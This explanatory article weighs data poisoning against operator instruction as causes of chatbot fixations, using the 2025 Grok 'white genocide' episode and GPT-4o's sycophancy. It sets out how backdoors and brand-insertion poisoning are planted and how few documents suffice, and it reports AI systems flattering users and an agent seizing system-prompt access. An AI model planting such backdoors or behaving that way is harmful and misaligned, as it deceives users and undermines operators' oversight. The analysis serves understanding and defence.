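# Data poisoning or operator instruction: finding the cause of a chatbot's strange outputs

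## The parts of a chatbot service and who can change them

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots use a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage a word or so at a time. Some companies offer their models to the public as a service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Elon Musk's xAI does with Grok. The operator is the company or team that runs such a service and controls its settings.

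Chatbots occasionally develop a fixation, returning to one topic in answers to unrelated questions. In May 2025, for example, Grok brought "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Outsiders who see a fixation tend to suspect either data poisoning, in which someone plants material that the model learns from or looks up, or a deliberate instruction from the operator. Both can produce the same transcript, as following a single question through a service shows.

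### One question, from training to answer

Take an invented hardware retailer with a chatbot on its website. A customer types: how long does this paint take to dry?

Much of what determines a chatbot's answer happens long before the user asks a question. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, first pretrains it on books, papers and web pages. The model repeatedly tries to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in these texts, and after each batch of attempts a training program adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Developers commonly get this much text by scraping the web, and few publish key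 details about their sources.

Pretraining produces a model that is fluent but not yet a useful assistant, so the developer continues with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with a mix of reward signals (such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer) and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In an April 2025 update, one signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which gave ordinary users a small, indirect influence on the weights.

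The retailer has probably done none of this. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often handle data collection, training and deployment, and a retailer would normally build its chatbot on somebody else's model. xAI and OpenAI are both developer and operator, so it is easy to forget that the roles differ. In either arrangement, the weights stay fixed while the model answers a question such as the one about paint.

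When the customer presses send, the retailer's software assembles an input. The input begins with the system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* describes the service adding this text to every query, with prompts ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to long lists of restrictions. The software then adds the conversation so far or, on a social network, the thread of posts in which somebody tagged the chatbot. It may also search the web or a document store for passages that match the question, in this case perhaps the paint's data sheet. Some services also add memories, which are notes kept from the same user's earlier conversations.

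All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions are not kept separate, so a sentence on a web page can work as an instruction. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers train models to trust the system prompt over a passage from a search, but this is a learned tendency, and no current defence gives full protection.

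The model then writes an answer, which a filter may check before the customer sees it. Typical filters classify questions or answers as harmful and end the exchange early. A filter can therefore hide a fixation, but it is unlikely to be the cause, since most filters only block text and don't write it.

### The formula for an answer's causes

The whole arrangement fits in one expression:

P(answer | question; weights, system prompt, retrieved text)

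P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression is the probability that the model writes a particular answer to a particular question, given the current weights, system prompt and retrieved text. "Answer" means the full text of a reply before any filtering, and "question" means the user's latest message. The weights store what the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning. The system prompt is the operator's text. "Retrieved text" means everything else the software puts into the input, including search results, documents, stored memories and earlier messages in the conversation or thread.

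A probability is the right quantity because the model does not settle on a single reply. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. The chance of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | …) = P(token 1 | …) × P(token 2 | token 1, …) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, …) × …

The same question can therefore get different answers on two tries, so one strange reply is weak evidence of anything. Each token already written becomes part of the input for the next, which may be why an answer that has drifted onto a topic often stays there.

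In these terms, a fixation is a raised probability of mentioning one topic in answers to many questions unrelated to it. Because the questions have nothing relevant in common, the cause has to be among the terms after the semicolon. But users see only questions and answers. A change in the weights and a change in the system prompt can raise the probability by the same amount, so users can't tell from a single reply which term changed.

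### Who can write to each part

The parts differ a great deal in who has access to them and in how long a change takes to show.

| Part | Who can write to it | How soon a change shows | Which questions it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text the developer collects; the developer's staff | Months, when a newly pretrained model goes into service | Potentially any; sometimes only those with a particular trigger | Retrain without the material, or go back to an older model |
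| Fine-tuning data and ratings | The developer's staff, hired writers and raters, users who rate answers | Weeks to months, at the next model update | Potentially any; sometimes only those with a particular trigger | Restore the earlier weights, or retrain |
| Weights, altered directly | Staff who control training or release; an outside supplier of the model | Hours to days after release | Potentially any | Restore a trusted copy |
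| System prompt | The operator's staff; an intruder who gains their access | Minutes to hours | Every question, unless the wording narrows it | Restore the old text |
| Web pages and documents | Anyone who can publish a page that the search finds, or add to the document store | Hours to weeks, once the search can find the text | Those whose search brings up the text | Remove or block the source |
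| Stored memories | The user, the memory software, and sometimes text the model has read | The next conversation | Usually one user's questions | Delete the memory |
| Conversation or thread | The user and, on a social network, other people who post | At once | That conversation or thread | Start a new one |
| Filter | The operator's staff | Minutes to hours | Those whose question or answer matches its rule | Change the rule |

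The times are orders of magnitude, and several are estimates from how the parts work. An incident in April 2025 provides real dates for fine-tuning and the system prompt. A retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI, the company released the new weights on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night it edited the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took around 24 hours. GPT-4o had received five major updates in roughly a year, about one every ten weeks, so some time could pass before a new batch of fine-tuning examples was used.

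A sudden change in a chatbot's outputs does not prove that somebody edited the prompt, because new weights can also cause one. In the April release, the effects of earlier training reached users within about two days of the start of the release. Planted training data may likewise take months to reach users through a new model, but its effects may then appear overnight.

### Data poisoning and operator instruction

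Data poisoning here means planting material in what a model learns from, or in what it looks up, to change its outputs. Training-time poisoning plants the material in the training data, which changes the model's weights. Retrieval-time poisoning does not change the weights, because the material is in web pages, documents or stored memories that the model reads while answering.

Specialists do not all use the word this way. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues reserves "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Their taxonomy lists tampering with a document store as "knowledge base poisoning", but they class it with indirect prompt injection, the planting of text in outside material that a model will read. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a security organisation's list of risks, uses a broader definition that includes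 embedding data, meaning text that software converts into lists of numbers. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, say the term is underspecified even among researchers. They count only attacks on training and fine-tuning, and they separate data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data with its own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over finished weights. The hardware retailer would have reason to care about model poisoning because it did not train its own model.

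So one expert can deny that a chatbot "was poisoned" and another can affirm it while they agree on every fact of the case.

An operator instruction is a change to the chatbot's behaviour that someone with the operator's access makes on purpose, with or without management's approval. The system prompt is the obvious place to make one, but adding fine-tuning examples or a rule about which sources to search also counts.

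In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin attributed the line to an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI, said Musk was not involved, and said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. In a post that Czopek quotes, Babuschkin wrote that the employee "thought it would help". If his account is right, the line was an operator instruction even though xAI disowned it.

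The two terms can also overlap. "Data poisoning" describes how and why someone changed the chatbot, while "operator instruction" describes what access that person had. An employee who secretly plants examples in a training set fits both.

### Part, author and intent

In public arguments about a misbehaving chatbot, people often treat three questions as one: which part of the service was changed, who changed it, and whether that person intended the effect. Those who say "The company told it to say that" typically assume that an employee used the system prompt to get exactly this result, while those who say "Somebody poisoned it" assume that a malicious outsider tampered with the training data. Evidence for one of these assumptions is often taken as evidence for the rest.

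Even insiders can attribute a problem to different parts of the service. On 29 April 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quoted OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the sycophantic GPT-4o had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Three days later OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training, where new reward signals had weakened the one that limited flattery, and said that user memory had made it worse in some cases. These accounts can both be true, since weights, prompt and memories all affect the probability of an output. But fixing a problem by changing one part is poor evidence that the part caused it, since a new system prompt reduced behaviour that OpenAI itself blames mainly on the weights.

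The list of possible authors extends beyond a chatbot company's staff and customers, because outsiders can contribute to training data and sometimes gain access to system prompts. Most pretraining data is text that outsiders wrote on the web, and companies sometimes invite them to contribute more. According to Czopek, Musk asked X users in June 2025 for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements with which to train Grok. The replies included the claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. System prompts are better guarded, but not always well. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a security firm's AI agent, starting without credentials, gained write access in February 2026 to 95 system prompts of the consultancy McKinsey's internal chatbot.

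A person can change a chatbot deliberately without intending the effect. OpenAI, for example, retrained GPT-4o on purpose but did not want it to flatter users. The definition of an operator instruction requires only that the change be deliberate, whereas the definition of data poisoning requires that someone planted the data for a purpose.

The answers can combine freely. Suppose the hardware retailer's chatbot starts to warn about lead water pipes in replies about paint, delivery times and garden chairs. A sales manager may have added a line to the system prompt to advertise the firm's pipe-replacement service in every answer. Or the manager may have wanted the line to apply only to plumbing questions and worded it badly, so that the part and the author are the same but the intent is different. An outsider with a stolen password could also have typed the identical line, which would be an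 attack through the prompt without any poisoned data.

The retailer's chatbot could answer a customer's question about paint with a warning about lead pipes even if nobody had changed its prompt. An engineer with a grievance might add several hundred invented customer conversations to the fine-tuning set, all ending with lead pipes. That would be both training-time poisoning by an insider and an operator instruction. A rival firm might instead fill the retailer's review pages with warnings about pipes, knowing that the chatbot searches those pages before it answers. Worried customers might also write the same reviews in good faith after a local news story, in which case nobody would have poisoned anything.

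## The Grok episode of May 2025 and its two explanations

A real case similar to the lead-pipe warnings occurred in May 2025. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. An academic told CNN that the cause could be either a decision inside xAI or data poisoning by outsiders. Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk had recently sold to xAI. Users tag the account in a thread, often asking only "is this true?", and it replies in public, so anyone could see these replies as they appeared.

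### The events of 12 to 15 May

The South African version of the "white genocide" claim is that murders of white farmers amount to a campaign to wipe them out. Journalists, courts and human-rights groups have widely disputed it, as VentureBeat noted. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has promoted it for years. The claim was in the news that week because the Trump administration had brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees on Monday 12 May.

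On Tuesday 13 May, Musk reposted a video of white crosses lining a South African road and added "So many crosses". The original poster had claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses honour victims of every race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. One such reply compared 806 murders in farm attacks between 2010 and August 2023 with more than 19,000 murders nationwide in 2019. It also called racial motives "debated" and claims of persecution "complex", so it rejected the claim about the crosses more firmly than the wider idea of racial persecution.

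The off-topic replies came on Wednesday 14 May. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, a baseball podcast's account asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok gave a figure, then continued with "Regarding the South African context" and moved on to farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Another user asked for a description of somebody "in the style of pirate". Gold reported for CNN, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries*, that Grok began sensibly and then changed the subject to South Africa, still in a pirate voice ("'tis a stormy claim!"). When journalists at Gizmodo asked "is this true?" under a comedy writer's photograph of his puppy, the reply did not mention the puppy.

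Many other replies that afternoon were normal. Under a famous joke post about spending $3,600 on candles, Grok correctly told the same journalists that the budget was satire, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About 'White Genocide'*. It is unclear what share of replies went wrong. Somebody had deleted many of the strange ones by late Wednesday afternoon, and the puppy reply was gone by 6:45 p.m. Eastern time. The surviving record therefore consists largely of screenshots, and because people rarely take screenshots of ordinary answers, it probably makes the fixation look more complete than it was.

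By Thursday the replies had largely stopped. When Fortune (2025) asked about the claim that day, Grok called it "widely debunked". xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day by then, and it posted an explanation only on Thursday night. Until then, outside experts had to reason from the transcripts and the timing. European outlets date xAI's post to 16 May because of the time difference.

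### Three arguments from the transcripts

Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that he thought xAI was adding text about "white genocide" in front of whatever users sent. He reasoned that a subtler method that altered the weights would have affected only relevant questions, whereas Grok was ignoring what people asked. Altering the weights would also have taken much longer, he said, and the change looked hasty and careless.

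His argument from speed depends on when the work began. A sudden start to the outputs does not by itself point to the prompt, as OpenAI's sycophancy episode had shown a few weeks earlier. But if somebody was reacting to Tuesday's fact-checks, they had less than a day, which is enough time to edit a prompt but hardly enough to train, test and release a model. The argument is strong if that was the motive, which nobody had established.

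The argument from irrelevance is weaker, because changes inside a model can also affect unrelated answers. Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, told 404 Media about two ways this could happen. One was fine-tuning that overfitted, meaning that the model applied a newly learned pattern far too widely. Suppose that xAI had deliberately trained Grok on a few hundred sample answers about South Africa, intending to change only how it answered questions on that subject. Grok might instead have learned to give that answer to almost any question, which xAI would not have intended.

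Riedl's other example was deliberate steering of the model's internals. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, located the internal activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. Asked how to spend $10, the altered Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. "One doesn't do that by accident," Riedl said of such steering. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that it is also far more work than editing a prompt. Claude worked the bridge into its answer, whereas Grok often answered the question and then added a paragraph about farm murders, or skipped the question. This difference slightly favours text added to the prompt over an amplified concept as the explanation.

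Riedl also thought a system prompt was a plausible cause, and his reason helps explain why some of Grok's replies were normal. He said models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user. An instruction to discuss South Africa conflicts with almost every question a user might ask, so Grok could have followed the instruction in one reply and answered the user's question in the next, even if nobody had written a rule about when to bring up South Africa.

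Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and received an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Cheddar, that chatbot outputs usually vary a great deal, but Grok kept making nearly identical points. From this she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response "or variations on that response" and had made a mistake that caused it to appear too often.

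Taken literally, hard-coding means writing a fixed text into the software, and no fixed text would have come out in pirate talk. But the replies to the baseball, pirate and puppy posts followed the same outline in different words. In each, Grok cited AfriForum, a group that campaigns for Afrikaners, and then countered it with court rulings or judgments and official crime figures. Grok was evidently composing new text from common material. That material could have been a passage in the prompt, but it could equally have been what Grok had learned about the subject in pretraining, in which case anything that raised the subject would have produced the same points. Golbeck's observation is good evidence that the replies had a common cause, but much weaker evidence about which part of the service it was in.

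### Harris's poisoning hypothesis

David Harris, a lecturer in AI ethics and technology at UC Berkeley, gave CNN the two explanations that outsiders tend to suggest. He thought it "very possible" that Musk or someone on his team had wanted Grok to hold certain political views and that the change was not working as intended. The other possibility was data poisoning, in which outside actors feed in so many posts and queries that doing so "poisons the system and changes how it thinks". Gold reports no further argument for either explanation, and Harris did not say how likely he thought the second was.

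His description of poisoning conflates two mechanisms. Outsiders might flood X with posts that Grok retrieves while answering (retrieval-time poisoning), or their posts and queries might enter Grok's training data and alter its weights. The phrase "changes how it thinks" suggests the second mechanism, which would have required training on live posts. The evidence available on Wednesday night has different implications for each mechanism.

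| What outsiders could see | If someone edited the system prompt | If Grok read a flood of posts while answering | If xAI trained Grok on new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies began suddenly | Expected | Expected | Possible, but a response to that week's news would need training and release within days |
| Questions about puppies and baseball set them off | Expected if the wording was broad or careless | Requires the same posts, or similar ones, in unrelated inputs | Possible if the training overfitted |
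| Many replies stayed normal | Possible if the model sometimes favoured the user's question | Expected if only some inputs contained the posts | Possible |
| They stopped within hours | Expected once someone restored the old text | Requires an end to the flood, or a change to what Grok reads | Requires xAI to bring back older weights, or to block the replies |

Training on live posts explains the episode poorly. For outsiders to change Grok's weights in response to the refugee story, xAI would have had to collect their posts, train on them and release the new model within a couple of days, without noticing how it answered questions about baseball. Sending Grok many queries would not have changed its weights either, unless xAI had trained on those too. An attacker could have planted the material months earlier, but then the release of the poisoned model in the same week the refugees arrived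 would have been a coincidence.

One small piece of evidence also counts against a lasting change to Grok's model. In March, a user asked Grok about a post in which Musk complained that the media never mention white genocide, and Grok replied that no trustworthy sources backed him up. According to Gizmodo, the user asked on 14 May whether anything had changed, and Grok again found no credible evidence for the claim. If a flood of posts had retrained Grok to affirm a white genocide, the change should have been easiest to see in its answer to a direct question. However, this is a single reply and its exact time is unclear, so Grok may have written it before the strange outputs began.

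The other route, through posts that Grok reads, was more plausible. X users were discussing the topic widely that week, and Musk's post about the crosses had 43 million views by Wednesday. If Grok's software had been adding popular posts to every input, a question about a puppy could have arrived with several posts about South African farmers attached. But no one had shown that it did this, and a search for posts relevant to a puppy should not bring up farm murders. Even if the software did work that way, the posts might have come from ordinary users arguing about the news rather than from a poisoner.

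Later events showed that posts can influence Grok without any training. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". Old instructions had returned to the prompt and encouraged Grok to match the tone of earlier posts in a thread. This makes Harris's idea less far-fetched, but it does not fit the May episode well, since a thread about a puppy presumably contained nothing about South Africa for Grok to match.

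Observers on 14 May also had a precedent for operator instruction. In February, Grok's prompt had contained a line about Musk and Trump that xAI called unapproved, according to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Someone inside the company could evidently change the prompt on a political subject without effective review. Harris offered no comparable case of outsiders causing a chatbot to fixate on a subject by flooding it with posts. He was right to mention poisoning, because the public evidence could not exclude it, but his first explanation, operator instruction, was already much the better one.

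### What xAI confirmed

On Thursday night xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and values. Whoever made it had bypassed the code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to add checks on its employees' access, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its prompts.

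If this is accurate, the cause was an operator instruction that management had not approved. The account also matches what Guzdial had inferred and what Platformer called "the leading theory".

xAI was explaining its own failure, and outsiders could not inspect the evidence. Its claim that the change was made to Grok's prompt is still fairly credible, because blaming a flood of posts by anonymous outsiders would have been more comfortable than admitting that its review process had failed for the second time in three months. The claim that nobody in authority approved the change deserves more caution because it protects the company's leadership.

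xAI may also have ways of adjusting Grok's politics other than the prompt. After the February incident, xAI said it had removed the offending line, but tests in April found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected further fine-tuning or some other control. A clean prompt therefore would not by itself show that a chatbot is free of political adjustment, though the April tests are not evidence of a second change in May.

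### What xAI left out

xAI did not publish the text of the change, and the missing line matters more than it might seem to. "A specific response on a political topic" could describe an order to bring up South Africa in every answer. It could also describe an instruction for questions about South Africa only, worded so badly that Grok applied it to puppies. The first would make the fixation intended, and the second would make it the sort of mistake that Golbeck and Harris had in mind. Grok offered its own versions of the instruction to several users, but a model's account of its prompt can be a confabulation. In July, by contrast, xAI quoted the lines that it held responsible, so the company was able to publish such details when it chose to.

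xAI did not name the person responsible or state outright that the person was an employee, although its promise to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review strongly implies it. Some coverage reported this as fact. The Associated Press first wrote that "someone" had made the change, then wrote "an employee at xAI" in a later version of its report in Newsday (2025). VentureBeat's account shows that the popular phrase "rogue employee" came from a joking reply by Grok. An intruder with stolen access could have made the same edit, though there is no public evidence of one.

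The motive is just as uncertain. Gizmodo suspected Musk himself but conceded that it had no proof. It also considered that staff might have seen Grok contradict Musk about the crosses and tried to bias it towards his view. VentureBeat suggested that a disgruntled employee might have been making a statement, or that an experiment might have gone wrong. The time of the edit, 3:15 in the morning, is consistent with all of these explanations.

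It is also unclear how long the change lasted, because xAI gave the minute it began but not the time it was removed. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated the numbers for political reasons. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed this reply to the same unauthorized change. But The Decoder reported in a 19 May update that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. If the change did cause the Holocaust reply, it was probably still in force somewhere on 15 May, after most of the South African replies had stopped.

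As of October 2026, no fuller account from xAI appears to be public. When SpaceX's preparations to sell shares brought Grok's record back into the news in May 2026, PC Gamer could only repeat the company's wording from the year before. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in California, claiming that it had fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety. Lawsuits sometimes reveal internal records, but there is no public sign yet that this one has produced the line someone added to Grok's prompt.

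## How poisoned training data can fix a model on a topic

Training-time poisoning explains the Grok episode poorly, but it could explain other fixations. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly made models mention a chosen name, or take a chosen attitude to a subject, by adding a modest amount of material to their training data. But much of this research concerns behaviours that most users would never see, and its most striking result, that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, does not come from a test of a fixation.

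### From a planted page to a changed answer

Suppose an attacker wants the hardware retailer's chatbot to bring up lead pipes in answers about paint. The retailer uses another company's model, so the attacker has to poison that company's training data.

The public web is the obvious place to plant poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for pretraining. Fine-tuning data comes from fewer places. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often save money by paying outsiders to write examples or by downloading public datasets, so an attacker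 could pose as either kind of supplier. It is less clear how easily that would work in practice.

The planted text then has to survive filtering. Developers try to remove spam, duplicates and low-quality pages, and a page that repeats one slogan a thousand times is easy to detect. They are less likely to remove a well-written article about lead pipes, because plumbing is an ordinary subject for a web page.

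Next comes the training itself. For each text, the training program calculates a loss, which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the words that actually followed:

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

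The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. Training on a planted page, like training on any other page, makes the model more likely to produce that page's wording in similar contexts. Whether this changes an answer about paint depends on how closely the question resembles those contexts and how much other training text supports a different answer.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on many ordinary conversations, and each answer about paint that does not mention lead pipes makes the planted behaviour slightly less likely. An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning set avoids some of this effect, though later rounds of fine-tuning may still remove the behaviour.

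Finally, the developer has to release the model and the retailer has to adopt it. Testers ask ordinary questions too, so they have a good chance of noticing a model that talks about pipes in every answer. They may still miss it or let it through, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Why a backdoor stays silent

An attacker can get past most of these obstacles with a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose that in every planted text an invented word comes just before the mention of lead pipes. The model could reduce its loss on these texts by making lead pipes more likely everywhere, but that would increase its loss on ordinary texts that do not mention them. Making pipes more likely only after the invented word barely affects the loss on ordinary texts, because none of them contain the word, so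 training tends towards this conditional behaviour.

Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Immediately after the poisoning, some of these phrases also caused the switch. Further training on clean text soon taught the model to ignore them, but its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. The clean text had therefore made the backdoor more precise, which made it harder to find by accident.

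An untriggered fixation has no such marker to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. If some training answers about paint mention lead pipes and others do not, the model has the lowest loss when its own probabilities match the proportion in the data:

P(topic | kind of question) ≈ poisoned examples of that kind ÷ all examples of that kind

Suppose a fine-tuning set of 50,000 conversations contains 250 poisoned ones, spread evenly over all subjects. If the model mentions the topic as often as its training data does, the topic will appear in about 0.5% of its answers. If the same 250 conversations all contained a trigger that appeared nowhere else, every example with the trigger would be poisoned, and the model would mention the topic nearly every time the trigger appeared. This rule is rough, since models also generalise from related examples and never fit their data perfectly,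 but it explains why a tiny amount of poison can produce either a very reliable backdoor or a barely noticeable fixation.

Anyone can run into an untriggered fixation by using the chatbot normally, but a backdoor with an obscure trigger could go unnoticed for years in a public chatbot that answered every question about paint correctly. Some cases fall in between, because the trigger can be a subject that many people ask about. Users would then see what looks like a bias on that subject.

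### How few documents a backdoor needs

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the percentage mattered.

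The researchers pretrained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common recommendation for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

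The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

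The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

| Model | All training tokens | Poisoned share | Roughly one poisoned token in |
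|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 600 million weights, usual data | 12 billion | 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion weights, usual data | 260 billion | 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach 0.27% of a dataset through Wikipedia, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

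A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers publish copies from many points during training. The team resumed pretraining a version with 6.9 billion weights and added the English-to-German backdoor. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A curve fitted to these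 results suggests that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth, although the researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce a different curve. The learning rate had a much larger effect, changing the number needed from 20 to 90 across the settings they tried.

The models in these attacks wrote gibberish, changed language or complied with harmful requests, and only after a trigger. None of the attacks made a model fixate on a topic. A constant number of poisoned documents is probably enough because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to dilute what the model learned from them. But it also contains many ordinary questions, so it should greatly dilute a fixation that needs no trigger. The claim that 250 web pages could make a chatbot talk constantly about one subject therefore goes well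 beyond what the experiments found.

Another limit of the study is that its largest pretrained model had 13 billion weights, a fortieth of the 520 billion in the NIST taxonomy's example, and the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant at that size. More importantly, the backdoors often did not survive later training. To simulate the stage in which developers teach a model good behaviour, the team fine-tuned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia similar training reduced it almost to zero. These examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, which would be harder for a developer who did not know what to look for. Still, ordinary clean data also weakened the backdoors, slowly in pretraining and almost completely after about 100,000 examples in one fine-tuning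 test.

Earlier findings conflict on whether backdoors survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish persisted through later fine-tuning, while those that make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors after pretraining. It is still unknown whether a developer's full training process would remove a backdoor planted on the web.

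### Brand names in ordinary answers

An older experiment comes much closer to a fixation. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to mention a brand in answers to questions about other things, with no trigger. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. In their method, AutoPoison, the attacker takes an ordinary request, adds an order to mention the brand, and has a capable model write the answer. The attacker then puts the original request and the answer into the training set without the added order, so the training examples show an assistant that keeps mentioning McDonald's in reply to normal questions.

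The team poisoned 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 examples and used the set to train models from Meta's open OPT family, ranging from 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. They then asked the models roughly 15,000 human-written questions from a separate collection and measured the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's, which rose as more of the examples were poisoned. One model's answers included a McDonald's-themed dinner party, a cologne that smells of an Egg McMuffin, and a list of famous Swedish companies with McDonald's in first place.

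That last answer has the main features of a fixation. The model mentioned an American restaurant chain although the question did not call for one and contained no special phrase to trigger the mention. Unlike Grok in many of its replies about South Africa, the model worked its topic into a real answer. A cruder attack, which inserted a phrase about the restaurant at random points in existing answers, had less effect than the fluent version. Poisoning through training may therefore be better at producing natural-sounding mentions than abrupt changes of subject, though one experiment is weak evidence.

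The researchers tried other targets too, and a fictional brand worked best. The models also learned to insert a particular web link, presenting it as a recipe in one answer and a video in another. Larger OPT models mentioned the planted brand more often. Llama 2, the newest model in the comparison, was less affected when 5% or less of the data was poisoned.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness, so those tests would not have caught the problem. They do not penalise a stray mention of hamburgers. A tester who read a few hundred answers would probably have noticed the mentions, at least at the higher rates of poisoning.

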